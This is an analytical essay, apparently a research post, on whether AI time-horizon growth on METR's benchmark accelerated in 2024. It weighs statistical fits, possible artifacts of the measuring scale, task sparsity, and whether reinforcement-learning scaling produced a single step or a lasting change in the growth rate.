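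*WeirdML Time Horizons*, a separate analysis of the benchmark, converts its scores into time horizons using a language model's predictions of human working times. The record horizon rose from about 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. One exponential fits the ten record-setting models well, with a doubling time of 4.8 months (95% interval 3.8 to 5.8). That is close to the 4.3 months METR found on TH1.1 for models since 2023. Progress on WeirdML was therefore fast after the reasoning models arrived, but it seems to have been fast before then too.

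The figures for individual models don't show a clear break either. From GPT-4 to o1-preview, the first reasoning model, the WeirdML horizon doubled about every 3.8 months. The doubling time after that depends on which model the later period starts with. From o1-preview to Claude Opus 4.6 it was six and a half months, which looks like a slowdown, but o1-preview scored unusually well for its date. If the period starts with o4-mini in April 2025 instead, the doubling time is about four and a half months.

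Epoch points out that the three measures that did speed up concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and where companies have deliberately tried to improve their models. A break on those measures may not extend to work that is harder to check.

### Four paths that fit equally well

METR first calculates a horizon for each model and then draws a line through the horizons. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis by Moss, instead estimates everything together from the task results. Each AI model has an ability, and each task has a difficulty that tends to rise with the logarithm of the time the task takes humans, though two tasks of the same length can differ a great deal in difficulty.

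Moss tried four paths for ability over time: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve that levels off. On TH1.1 data up to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, all four fitted about equally well. Their scores for predicting held-out results differed by at most about six points, but their forecasts were far apart, as the next table shows. The ranges in the table are 95% credible intervals, so each has a 95% probability of containing the date if the chosen path and the other assumptions are right.

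| Path of ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

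The straight line and the quadratic give average dates that are ten months apart for a one-month horizon and more than two and a half years apart for a 125-year horizon. Moss also tried a curve in which the horizon becomes infinite on a finite date. The data barely moved the estimate of that date from Moss's starting assumption, so they contain almost no information about it. The power law could have curved towards acceleration or slowdown, and the fit favoured acceleration.

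The tie between the four paths is weaker evidence than it first appears. Moss gives each AI model its own adjustment above or below the trend, so a model's results on some two hundred tasks mostly determine its estimated ability, whatever the trend looks like. If the score is calculated by hiding one task result at a time, as is usual for scores of this type, the shape of the trend will hardly affect it. Epoch's method of hiding all later models is a tougher test of a forecast.

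Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019 and that some of Moss's paths probably wouldn't fit the early years well. Kwa guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. Older data should narrow the choice because a quadratic has a lowest point, and before that point it has horizons shrinking over time. In the worked example the lowest point is just over three years before the break, and a few measurements from before then would show that this is wrong.

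Moss then refitted the four paths to all the models. The scores narrowed to within about three points of each other, so the older data did not show which path fits best. They did show a kink around the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, which a single smooth trend fits poorly. Moss had not fitted a line with a bend, the shape the kink most obviously suggests, because the programs take a long time to run.

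### Too few models after the break

All these analyses depend on a small number of models. METR (2026) counted 17 record-setting models on TH1 and 11 on TH1.1. The early suggestion of a speed-up in 2024 was based on six models, according to *METR Time Horizons*.

The pace of growth is erratic from one record to the next. On the TH1.1 figures, the horizon doubled in about 50 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3. The doubling time then rose to 140 days up to GPT-5 and 190 days up to Claude Opus 4.5, before falling to about 60 days up to Claude Opus 4.6. Someone looking at the data in November 2025 could have concluded that a burst was ending, and three months later that growth was accelerating.

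The newest models have the most influence on whether a fitted curve bends upwards, and METR measures them least precisely. Cotra gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The low end would mean no progress since Claude Opus 4.5, two and a half months earlier, while the high end would mean the horizon had doubled every three weeks since then. Epoch's least-squares fits gave every point the same weight, so they didn't account for these differences in precision.

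Models share some of these errors, so the errors partly cancel in an estimate of the average slope. They cancel less well in an estimate of a change in slope, because the older models' horizons are determined by short tasks and the newer models' by long ones.

Gaps in the record also make the trend harder to interpret. After its May 2026 update, for example, METR still listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 as recent models without a time horizon. If a missing model would have set a record, the chart shows the gain too late and exaggerates the improvement of the next measured model.

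### Fits that include models from late 2026

The data behind Kinniment and colleagues' 3.6-month doubling time include models from the second half of 2026. But a single doubling time describes steady exponential growth, and doesn't show whether a changing doubling time would have fitted better. ErnestScribbler also refitted METR's trend in late November to test the effect of uncertainty in human completion times. That analysis couldn't rule out that METR tended to give harder tasks to stronger people. If METR did this, the human times for long tasks are too short, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows.

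A rougher test is how well the January trends predicted the autumn. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes in November 2025. Ten months of growth from there would give about 27 hours at the TH1.1 rate since 2023, or about 57 hours at the rate since 2024. If each doubling instead took a tenth less time than the one before, the forecasts would be about 30 and 83 hours. The reported result for GPT-6 Astra, about 40 hours, falls inside both ranges, so after most of a year the new data still fit either steady growth or acceleration.

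The best statistical case for a further speed-up comes from a different measure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data, including the company's capabilities index, AECI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports the assessment's main estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Most of that earlier period came after the 2024 break. If the estimate is right, Anthropic's progress has sped up again since the 2024 step.

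The AECI data have the same ambiguities as the time horizons. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a one-off jump at Anthropic's Mythos model and no other change, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. With them included, the index has grown about 1.9 times as fast as before. dprkay found that a jump plus a steeper slope fits well, but also noticed that two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones. Their scores differ from those of the public models by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, equivalent to about three weeks of progress, so they are probably versions of the same underlying models. If so, they add less independent evidence than two separate models would. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't repeat the full analysis.

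Public time horizons show no matching second speed-up so far. Growing from 5 hours 20 minutes to 40 hours in ten months means doubling every 105 days, slightly slower than the 89 days METR found for models since 2024. If the 40-hour estimate is off by a factor of two, the true doubling time could be anywhere from about 80 to 160 days, and the change of task suite adds more uncertainty. But if the growth rate had doubled, the horizon would be in the hundreds of hours by now.

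The evidence for a break in 2024 is good. The bent line had the best BIC, separate lines for reasoning models did best on three of Epoch's four measures, and Moss's smooth paths fit poorly at about the same date. The fits are much less informative about the period since then. They are compatible with a steady exponential at the new rate, with moderate acceleration, and with a burst that ends next year. Nearly all of them also assume that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that this assumption fails for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, so some of the break may be an artifact of the scale.

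## Whether the speed-up comes from the measuring scale

METR records which tasks a model passes and converts the results into minutes and hours using the human times assigned to those tasks. Certain errors in the tasks or the times could bend the trend without any change in the models.

Most errors in METR's estimates of task length would not bend the trend. If every estimate is off by the same factor, the slope doesn't change. If the error grows steadily with length, so that METR's figure for a task is proportional to, say, the true time raised to the power 1.2, the whole trend is 20% too steep, before 2024 as well as after. An error would bend the trend only if it started or stopped at a particular task length. The growth rate would then seem to change when the best models reached that length.

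### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

Nguyen and Fithian found a candidate at about the right length. They took METR's public TH1.1 results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and asked how the human time for a task relates to its difficulty for an AI. Their main model has two parts. The chance p that an AI passes a task depends on the AI's ability α and the task's difficulty θ:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − βθ

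The constant β is the same for every AI, so a one-unit gain in ability adds the same amount to the log-odds of success on every task. The difficulty of a task depends on its human time t:

θ = f(log₂ t) + deviations for the task and its family

The function f converts human time into difficulty. METR's usual method in effect assumes that f is a straight line, so every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian allowed any smooth curve that never falls, and estimated it together with the abilities and difficulties. They also gave less weight to repeated runs, because later runs add little information. Every run had the same outcome for 83% of AI-task pairs, compared with about 60% expected under METR's assumptions.

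The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. For an AI, a typical 25-minute task is barely harder than a typical 3-minute one. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Nguyen and Fithian tested the curve by hiding a fifth of the task families at a time and predicting the hidden results. The curved version beat the straight one on all 12 of their scores. Much of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era, and the curved version's horizon estimates for some of these AIs fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest AIs, the curved and straight versions nearly coincide.

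The timing of the speed-up looks suspicious, because most attempts to date it put it in or close to the period when the record left the flat stretch. GPT-4 was already inside the stretch in March 2023, with a TH1.1 horizon of 3.5 minutes, and GPT-4o was still there in May 2024, at 5 minutes. By February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached an hour. The record therefore left the stretch during the nine months between the releases of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview and o1 also came out in those months.

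A flat stretch could cause a temporary burst in the chart that leaves the horizon above its earlier trend, even if ability grows at a constant rate. Suppose each doubling of the time humans need makes a task one unit harder, except that the whole stretch from 2 to 30 minutes adds only one unit. Suppose also that ability rises by one unit every seven months. The true horizon then doubles every seven months until it reaches 2 minutes, goes from 2 to 30 minutes in the next seven months, and returns to doubling every seven months.

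### Why the flat stretch does not explain the speed-up

In that example, the fast growth stops at 30 minutes, whereas real horizons kept growing quickly beyond that point. The twelvefold rise from GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which crossed most of the flat stretch, took about nine months. The next twelvefold rise, from one hour to Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours, was entirely above the stretch and took about eleven months. At a seven-month doubling time, a twelvefold rise would have taken 25 months.

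Another, more direct reason is that METR's standard horizons assume a straight line, so they don't rise quickly across the flat stretch as the true horizon does in the example. Nguyen and Fithian compared the standard horizons of record-setting AIs with the abilities from their own model, after rescaling the abilities linearly. The two series were almost identical, with an R² of 0.996. The typical gap is therefore about 6% of the spread in log horizons, or a fifth of a doubling if that spread is around three doublings. METR's standard horizons track ability more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons do.

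So the speed-up on METR's chart is also a speed-up in ability, because a linear rescaling can't add or remove a bend. Human completion times have little influence on the ability estimates. They provide a starting guess for each task's difficulty, which is then adjusted to fit the results of all 26 AIs. The choice of tasks still matters, because the estimates only measure ability at METR's tasks.

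Nguyen and Fithian point out that the close match was not guaranteed, because it depended on the flat stretch being short compared with the whole range. If the curve really is flat there, METR's numbers for GPT-4-era models measure ability and are not, strictly speaking, time horizons. That is a problem for stating what GPT-4 could do in human minutes, but much less of a problem for judging whether growth sped up.

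The problem could return with longer tasks. TH1.1 has no tasks over 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer ones should continue the nearly straight line. A flat region between one week and one month, for example, would make measured horizons in that range grow too fast and look like a new acceleration, while a steep region would look like a slowdown. The November suite includes tasks longer than 30 hours.

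### Human times for the longest tasks

Critics have also questioned the human times. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph* (2026), estimates that METR had about three successful human attempts per task in the original study. METR found the contractors mainly through its employees' professional networks and paid them by the hour, with bonuses for speed. Witkin argues that hourly pay rewarded slow work and that METR's confidence intervals leave out the uncertainty in human times.

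Witkin thinks these flaws probably inflate long horizons more than short ones, whereas defenders of the chart usually say they inflate all horizons alike. A specialist might finish a "long" task in far less time than METR's contractors took, but could save little time on a very short one. Correcting the times for long tasks would then make the trend less steep.

The objection is right in principle, but another of Witkin's points has the opposite effect. METR reviewed 50 recordings of its contractors and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they spent 25% to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Such overhead would hardly matter on an eight-hour task, so subtracting it everywhere would lower the horizons of the 2024 models more than those of later ones, and growth since then would look even faster.

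If the record had doubled every seven months, it would have risen from one hour in February 2025 to about three hours a year later, when METR's estimate was 12. For the measuring scale to explain the whole speed-up, METR would have to be overstating the length of its 12-hour tasks about fourfold relative to its one-hour tasks. The overstatement would have to be about sixfold to explain GPT-6 Astra's working week. Errors that large do occur for single tasks, but it is much less likely that nearly all the long tasks share one.

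Smaller errors could still distort the recent trend. In its January note on the measure's limitations, METR argues that errors related to task length should hardly affect the long-run doubling time, because the longest tasks are roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest. But METR's Tom Cunningham is concerned, according to the same note, that most of the longer tasks have no timed human attempts, so METR could misjudge the acceleration in 2025 if it systematically misestimates their length.

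The break in 2024 doesn't depend much on these guesses, because the record time horizon was an hour or less until early 2025, and METR had timed people on most of the shorter tasks. The measured growth since late 2025 depends on them much more, because the record has moved into the range where nearly all human times are estimates. If those estimates are too high, they could create the appearance of a second acceleration or hide a slowdown.

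ErnestScribbler's November 2026 check supports the distinction between levels and trends, because its variations changed the horizons a great deal but the doubling times by less than 10%. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Even if the oldest model had the smallest increase and the newest the largest, this would add only a fifth of a doubling to the growth over the whole period.

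The only bias that ErnestScribbler couldn't test is that more skilled people may have done the harder tasks, which would hide an acceleration. If the people on 12-hour tasks worked twice as fast as those on one-hour tasks, the chart leaves out one doubling between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6. The doubling time over that year would then be about 75 days instead of 97. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data.

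### Readings near the top of the suite

Another problem is that the suite contains few tasks the newest models fail. Alexander Barry examined how much this matters in a study of modelling assumptions that METR (2026) published in March. Most of the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models and had less effect on older ones, which suggests that the original assumptions exaggerate recent growth.

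One reason is the shape of the logistic curve, which gives failure on a very easy task almost no probability. Real models sometimes fail such tasks, and the fit can account for this only by making the whole curve shallower. When there are few failures on long tasks, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Barry demonstrated this by changing Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

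The error that METR corrected on 3 March 2026 worked in the same way. METR's software had been regularising the fits, which penalised steep curves and made every curve slightly too shallow. This tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, which made the trend too steep. The correction cut recent 50% horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. The record grew by six doublings between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5, so taking a third of a doubling off the end lengthens the doubling time from 93 days to about 99. The error therefore accounts for very little of the speed-up.

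Noise in the human times also inflates the longest time horizons. Barry compared METR's estimates with the times people later took, and found that about 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. In data this noisy, the tasks with the longest listed times are likely to be ones that METR overestimated. Barry simulated extra noise, measured how it changed the horizons, and extrapolated backwards to estimate what they would be without noise. The correction reduced Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by about a third but made no substantial difference to models before Claude Opus 4.5. The size of the correction is very uncertain, and Barry could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

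A few tasks can also have a large effect on a model's measured horizon. When Barry removed the 15% of tasks that are public, most models' horizons moved by 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%. Nearly all of that drop came from the machine learning research problems in RE-Bench. On one of them, the success rate rose from zero with Claude Opus 4.5 to 100% with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry found no sign that the model had memorised them.

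The table shows how these choices affect the growth rate. Its last column gives the doubling time from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, with the earlier model's time horizon held at one hour.

| Treatment of the data | Claude Opus 4.6's horizon | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fit | 12 h | 97 days |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as passed | 9 h | 109 days |
| Corrected for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min | 118 days |
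| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 122 days |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5 h 20 min | 143 days |

Even the last figure is well below seven months, so the finding of faster growth still holds. The evidence for a further acceleration is much less robust. On the standard fit, horizons doubled in about 60 days between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. On private tasks alone, the doubling time is roughly 170 days, assuming the older model's horizon stays at 5 hours 20 minutes. An upward bias in the estimates for only the newest models can make growth appear to accelerate when it hasn't, and it could equally hide the end of a period of faster growth.

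Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was too capable for TH1.1 to give a usable estimate of its horizon. Tokenfeed reports that METR evaluated an early version in March 2026 and put its horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The low end is below the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, and the high end is more than four times that estimate. When METR added the result to its chart on 8 May, it also added its warning about measurements above 16 hours. This result is compatible with both a stall and a sharp acceleration, so it shouldn't count as evidence for either.

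The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* asked METR for more tasks that take between 16 hours and five days. It also criticized METR for not testing models in the companies' own coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, which might have understated recent progress. The post was later corrected to say that METR had tested both tools and found no difference.

### Sparse tasks and a new suite

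Tasks were scarce in the middle of the original suite too. In *How to game the METR plot* (2025), shash42 counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range the record time horizon moved through during most of 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of the tasks that took one to two hours and none of the six that took two to four. Its measured horizon was 59 minutes. Most of the six were cybersecurity contests, which shash42 suspects Anthropic avoided training on for safety reasons.

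Having few tasks mainly adds noise. A lucky success on one or two tasks can make a model look months ahead, and an unlucky run can make progress seem to stop, but neither should happen more often to newer models. Over a few releases, this noise could look like a short burst of growth or hide a change in pace, but it is very unlikely to produce two years of faster growth.

shash42 also suspected that the exponential trend was close to automatic once METR assumed a logistic curve. A METR researcher replied that other curves give the same trend. The researcher attributes it to two facts: METR's tasks are spread fairly evenly over the logarithm of task length, and raw scores have risen at a roughly constant rate. This conversion does make modest gains look dramatic. A commenter noted that the scores of o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were about 66%, 70% and 75%, while their horizons roughly tripled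 from first to last. But a steady rise in scores would give a steady exponential, so the conversion alone doesn't explain why growth sped up.

METR's move to a new task suite, TH1.1, shortened the measured doubling times for recent growth but hardly changed the speed-up. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, including the human times of 26. Growth since 2024 was 1.51 times as fast as growth since 2023 on the old suite, and 1.47 times as fast on the new one.

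Joining two suites together is riskier. On METR's combined chart, the models before GPT-4 keep their old values, but the GPT-4 estimates are lower than before, by more than half for one version. This makes growth look slower before GPT-4 and faster after it, which artificially creates part of a step in 2023. A comparison between TH1.1 and the November suite could be wrong for the same reason, in either direction, unless it uses models that METR tested on both. Kinniment and colleagues also say in the title of their post that capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

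### Training on similar tasks

None of these corrections accounts for the possibility that companies have made their models especially good at the kind of task METR uses. The paper that introduced HCAST describes each task, and shash42 notes that many tasks in the critical range are cybersecurity contests and machine learning problems. A company could commission similar ones from outside suppliers. It could do so without having METR's chart in mind, since AI companies want to sell these skills anyway.

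A simpler version of the objection is that models copy answers from public sources. Witkin could confirm 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the original suite, and found that 11 of them had public solutions and another 10 consisted of public tasks. But if memorised answers were driving the trend, removing public tasks should lower the horizons of recent models generally, and in Barry's test only Claude Opus 4.6 had a large drop.

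Removing public tasks can't reveal whether models were trained on similar ones. METR acknowledged in a January note that any task a program can grade can also be used for training, which makes it hard to build a program-graded test that doesn't overstate real-world ability. If companies began this kind of training on a large scale in 2024, METR's chart would show a step up that was real for such tasks but not for software work in general. The growth rate might fall back once the training covered most types of task. If companies kept adding new types, the fast pace could continue for years without the same progress in other work.

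Other measures only partly rule out the measuring scale as the cause. *METR Time Horizons* notes that progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index also became about twice as fast in early 2024. METR's particular coding tasks and human times therefore can't be the whole explanation. But the index, like METR's tasks, leans towards skills that companies train for, and WeirdML, which leans that way less, shows no clear break.

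## The argument that reinforcement learning gave a single step

The usual explanation for the faster growth since 2024 is that companies began to train models by reinforcement learning (RL) on a large scale. Many people who accept this also expect the extra growth to end. RL at first used only a small share of the computing that went into a model, so companies could multiply it many times without spending much more in total. Once RL takes a large share of the computing budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget does. If horizons grew quickly because RL was growing quickly, their growth should then slow.

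This argument supports a temporary burst of faster growth. People sometimes use it to argue that growth has permanently moved to a faster rate, but that conclusion needs a further premise.

### How quickly RL runs out of room

Suppose RL starts at 1% of the computing used to train a model and grows tenfold every four months, while the total grows fourfold a year. After t months, RL's share is

share = 0.01 × 10^(t/4) / 4^(t/12)

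| Months | RL, relative to its start | Total, relative to its start | RL's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| 4 | 10 | 1.6 | 6% |
| 8 | 100 | 2.5 | 40% |
| 10 | 316 | 3.2 | 100% |

At a thousandfold a year, RL would catch up with the total in ten months. It would have to slow down before then, because a model also needs pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. RL reaches half of the total after eight and a half months, and its growth then falls to about fourfold a year.

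How long RL takes to catch up depends much less on its starting share than on its growth rate. If RL starts at a tenth of a percent, catching up takes 15 months instead of ten. It takes 17 months if RL grows tenfold every six months, and five years if RL grows tenfold a year.

The published figures are sparse but fit the quick version. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported using about 147,000 chip-hours to turn its base model into the reasoning model R1, released in January 2025. Pretraining the base model had taken about 2.7 million chip-hours, so the later training added between 5% and 6%. OpenAI said it had increased training compute by an order of magnitude between o1, its first reasoning model, and o3, released a little over four months later. In July 2025, xAI said it had run RL for Grok 4 at the scale of pretraining.

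In August 2025, a commenter on a forum post that extrapolated METR's horizons to 2030 thought that RL had almost caught up with pretraining in Grok 4 and possibly in GPT-5. But the comparison depends on whether compute is measured in chip time or arithmetic operations, as a reader of Ryan Greenblatt's August 2025 post about AI timelines pointed out. RL uses chips less efficiently because the model has to write out its attempts piece by piece, so in the same chip time, pretraining performs roughly four times as many operations. That reader also knew of no paper on the best ratio, and thought it could be anywhere from ten times as much RL as pretraining to one fortieth as much. If it were one fortieth, a company that started with RL at 1% of pretraining would have reached the useful limit within two months.

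More recent disclosures give the total computation used in training but not RL's share of it. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) credits the statement to Anthropic's Sam McCandlish and adds that many took far fewer. This weakens the third premise a little, because the limit on RL is how much computing a company chooses to use on one model. A company can raise that amount faster than it buys chips if it is willing to take computing away from customers or experiments.

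### Evidence that RL caused the speed-up

The timing of the faster growth fits the RL explanation reasonably well, though part of the growth in 2024 was recovery from a lull between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If horizons had doubled every seven months from GPT-4 onwards, they would have reached about 36 minutes by February 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes, which was only about five months ahead of that trend. Nearly all of the lead over the trend has built up since then, both while companies were scaling RL and afterwards.

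Better evidence comes from models that share a pretraining result but differ in later training. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower loss is better. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's losses alongside its internal capabilities index, AECI. Radar Digital gives two comparisons:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
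|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4.5 | Better than o3's | 137 |
| o3 | Worse than GPT-4.5's | 149 |

The Claude models gained 10 points in eight months with hardly any change in pretraining, and o3 beat GPT-4.5 by 12 points despite being built on a worse pretrained model. Training after pretraining can clearly produce large gains. These comparisons don't completely isolate the effect of RL, because reasoning models also use more inference compute per task, and Anthropic tested different models under different settings.

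The dates when individual companies sped up are another clue. In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page begun in 2024, nostalgebraist (2024) examined them using the Epoch Capabilities Index. The highest score on the index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, but most of the change came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no speedup then but had one of about the same size in late 2025, and Anthropic has since overtaken OpenAI.

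On this account, each company sped up once, by a factor of about two, and none is now moving at four times the original pace. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speed-up could be the same RL step, arriving a year later. METR instead thinks most of Anthropic's recent speed-up comes from AI help with research. If nostalgebraist is right, the best evidence for a second acceleration would disappear, because the industry's two apparent steps would be the same step taken by different companies at different times.

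Anthropic was already getting large gains from later training by February 2025, as the Sonnet figures show, so the first use of RL can't explain a break in late 2025. For RL to explain it, Anthropic's RL must have later become large enough to change the growth rate and not just raise the score. That is possible, as the Sonnet models gained about 1.3 points a month, roughly half the recent pace of AECI. But Anthropic hasn't published the RL figures needed to test it.

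### The missing premise

Even if RL caused the whole speed-up, a permanent increase in the growth rate does not follow. A simple model shows why. Let g be the number of horizon doublings per month and r the number of doublings of RL compute per month:

g = g₀ + b × r

Here g₀ is the horizon's old growth rate and r is the growth rate of RL compute, both in doublings per month, and b is the number of times the horizon doubles for each doubling of RL compute. The old seven-month doubling time makes g₀ equal to 0.143. When RL compute grows tenfold every four months, r is 0.83. Once it can grow only fourfold a year, r is 0.167.

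During the scale-up, a doubling time of 3.6 months means that g is 0.278. This gives

b = (0.278 − 0.143) / 0.83 = 0.16

Once RL can grow no faster than the total, g falls to 0.143 + 0.16 × 0.167, or 0.17, and the doubling time rises to 5.9 months. It doesn't return to seven months because RL is still growing with the total, whereas the old trend included almost no RL.

Horizons would keep doubling every 3.6 months after the scale-up only if b were about 0.81. But then they would have doubled every 37 days while RL was growing tenfold every four months. Even the fastest step between records, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3, had a doubling time of about 50 days, and it lasted less than two months. So if returns are constant, RL can't explain both the size of the 2025 speed-up and why it would continue permanently.

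The faster-steady version therefore requires that each doubling of computing, or each year of research, now lengthens horizons more than it used to. For example, another of Greenblatt's commenters thought that progress in software engineering might depend more on collecting training tasks than on computing. Programmers' public records of bugs and fixes provide many such tasks, and better models can help to collect and filter more. If suitable tasks were what limited progress, RL could keep improving models after its share of computing had levelled off.

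Anthropic's modest training totals are some evidence for better returns. Radar Digital reports that Kaplan attributes them to rapid algorithmic progress, meaning methods that get more ability from the same amount of computing. But the figures don't show when that progress sped up or whether it will stay fast.

Returns could also get worse as tasks become longer, because each attempt takes more compute and RL learns from completed attempts. If compute per attempt grows in proportion to the horizon, a tenfold rise in the horizon with a fourfold rise in RL compute leaves a company with 60% fewer attempts each year. One of Greenblatt's commenters gave an extreme example, in which an AI learning to do eight-month tasks might need more than two months for each attempt, making it hard to see how horizons could double every two months.

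### Who holds which version

In August 2025, Greenblatt leaned towards a one-off gain. The data seemed consistent with a bump when o3 came out, followed by progress closer to the historical average. The commenter who thought that RL had nearly caught up with pretraining drew a similar conclusion. If the RL boost stopped soon, it would only have brought the old trend forward by less than a year.

A forum post from February 2026 allowed for a longer burst, with growth slowing in 2026 and returning to a seven-month doubling time in 2027. Its author also concluded that progress may depend less on computing than people had thought, because companies had gained about two years of extra progress without increasing their computing any faster than before. That points against a single step, since a company that found one such method might find another.

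A commenter on Greenblatt's post argued that growth had moved to a faster but steady rate. In this view, companies had already taken the easiest gains from RL and inference compute, and those gains had produced the four-month doubling time. Further gains from both would sustain the fast trend but not speed it up again. nostalgebraist also describes progress after each company's break as roughly linear on the Epoch index, which means a steady rate on that index. Neither explains why returns should have improved permanently.

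One reader of the February post thought the burst was already over on METR's 80% horizons, which had looked flat after GPT-4, steep while companies scaled RL, and parallel to the old trend again after o3. This would matter if it held up, because an 80% success rate is closer to what users need than 50%. But METR describes the trends at 50% and 80% as very similar. METR also corrected a fitting error in March 2026 that had lowered 80% horizons relative to 50% ones and may have produced part of the pattern.

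### Inference compute as the main driver

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written a series of essays on AI scaling, argued in 2025 that RL's gains come mostly from inference compute. In his account, RL teaches a model to make good use of a long chain of reasoning, and most of the improvement comes from the chain's length. Ord found that RL improves models much less when answer length is held fixed.

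Part of the case rests on two charts that OpenAI published with o1. One showed scores on a mathematics contest rising with RL training compute, and the other with inference compute. Both used logarithmic scales, and Ord estimated that the RL line was about half as steep as the inference line. At that slope, an improvement that takes 100 times as much inference compute would take 10,000 times as much RL compute.

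If Ord is right, the cost of inference is a second reason the fast growth should end. A company pays for training once, but pays for inference every time someone uses the model. Going from short answers to long reasoning was affordable because short answers cost so little. Each further tenfold increase in reasoning length makes every use ten times as expensive, unless chips or methods improve enough to compensate. The February 2026 post accepted that this would soon return progress to its pre-2024 pace, though it also pointed readers to a response by Greenblatt.

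How much this matters for time horizons depends on what an agent costs relative to a person. A task that takes a person 40 hours costs about 40 times as much in wages as a one-hour task, so an agent's inference bill could rise 40-fold between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-6 Astra without the agent becoming more expensive relative to a person. In METR's original study, more than 80% of successful runs already cost less than a tenth of what a person would have charged. Inference costs would limit the trend only if they rose considerably faster than task length.

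Inference compute alone also doesn't raise a measured horizon indefinitely. The models behind the software results in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) had enough inference compute for their performance to level off. Giving an older model more would have helped it very little. RL raised that plateau, so much of what Ord attributes to inference compute needed RL first. The two explanations overlap, and the useful part of Ord's argument is the warning about cost.

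### If computing itself grows more slowly

Time horizons may also grow more slowly than the old trend. Whitfill and colleagues found that training compute historically grew three- to fourfold a year, and that time horizons grew at about the same rate. If horizons depend on compute in this way, slower compute growth would slow them too. If compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, compute would double once a year instead of twice, and a seven-month doubling time for horizons would become 14 months.

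In August 2025, the commenter who expected a one-time effect from RL made a forecast of this kind. Data centres already under construction would keep training compute on trend through 2027. The next step was a five-gigawatt site, which the commenter estimated would cost about $200 billion, including $140 billion for computing equipment. The commenter did not expect one by 2028 because there was not yet enough talk of such sites. Progress expected in 2030 on the old trend, after allowing for RL, might then arrive as late as 2032. That would still be enough for month-long tasks at a 50% success rate, but not at 80%.

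Growth in AI computing capacity has not slowed yet. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the capacity added each quarter has grown by about 2.5 times a year since 2024. That is lower than the fourfold growth in the illustration, but the figures measure different things, since new chips are also used to serve customers. If training did have to follow the slower rate, RL would reach the limit of the available computing a little sooner and grow more slowly afterwards.

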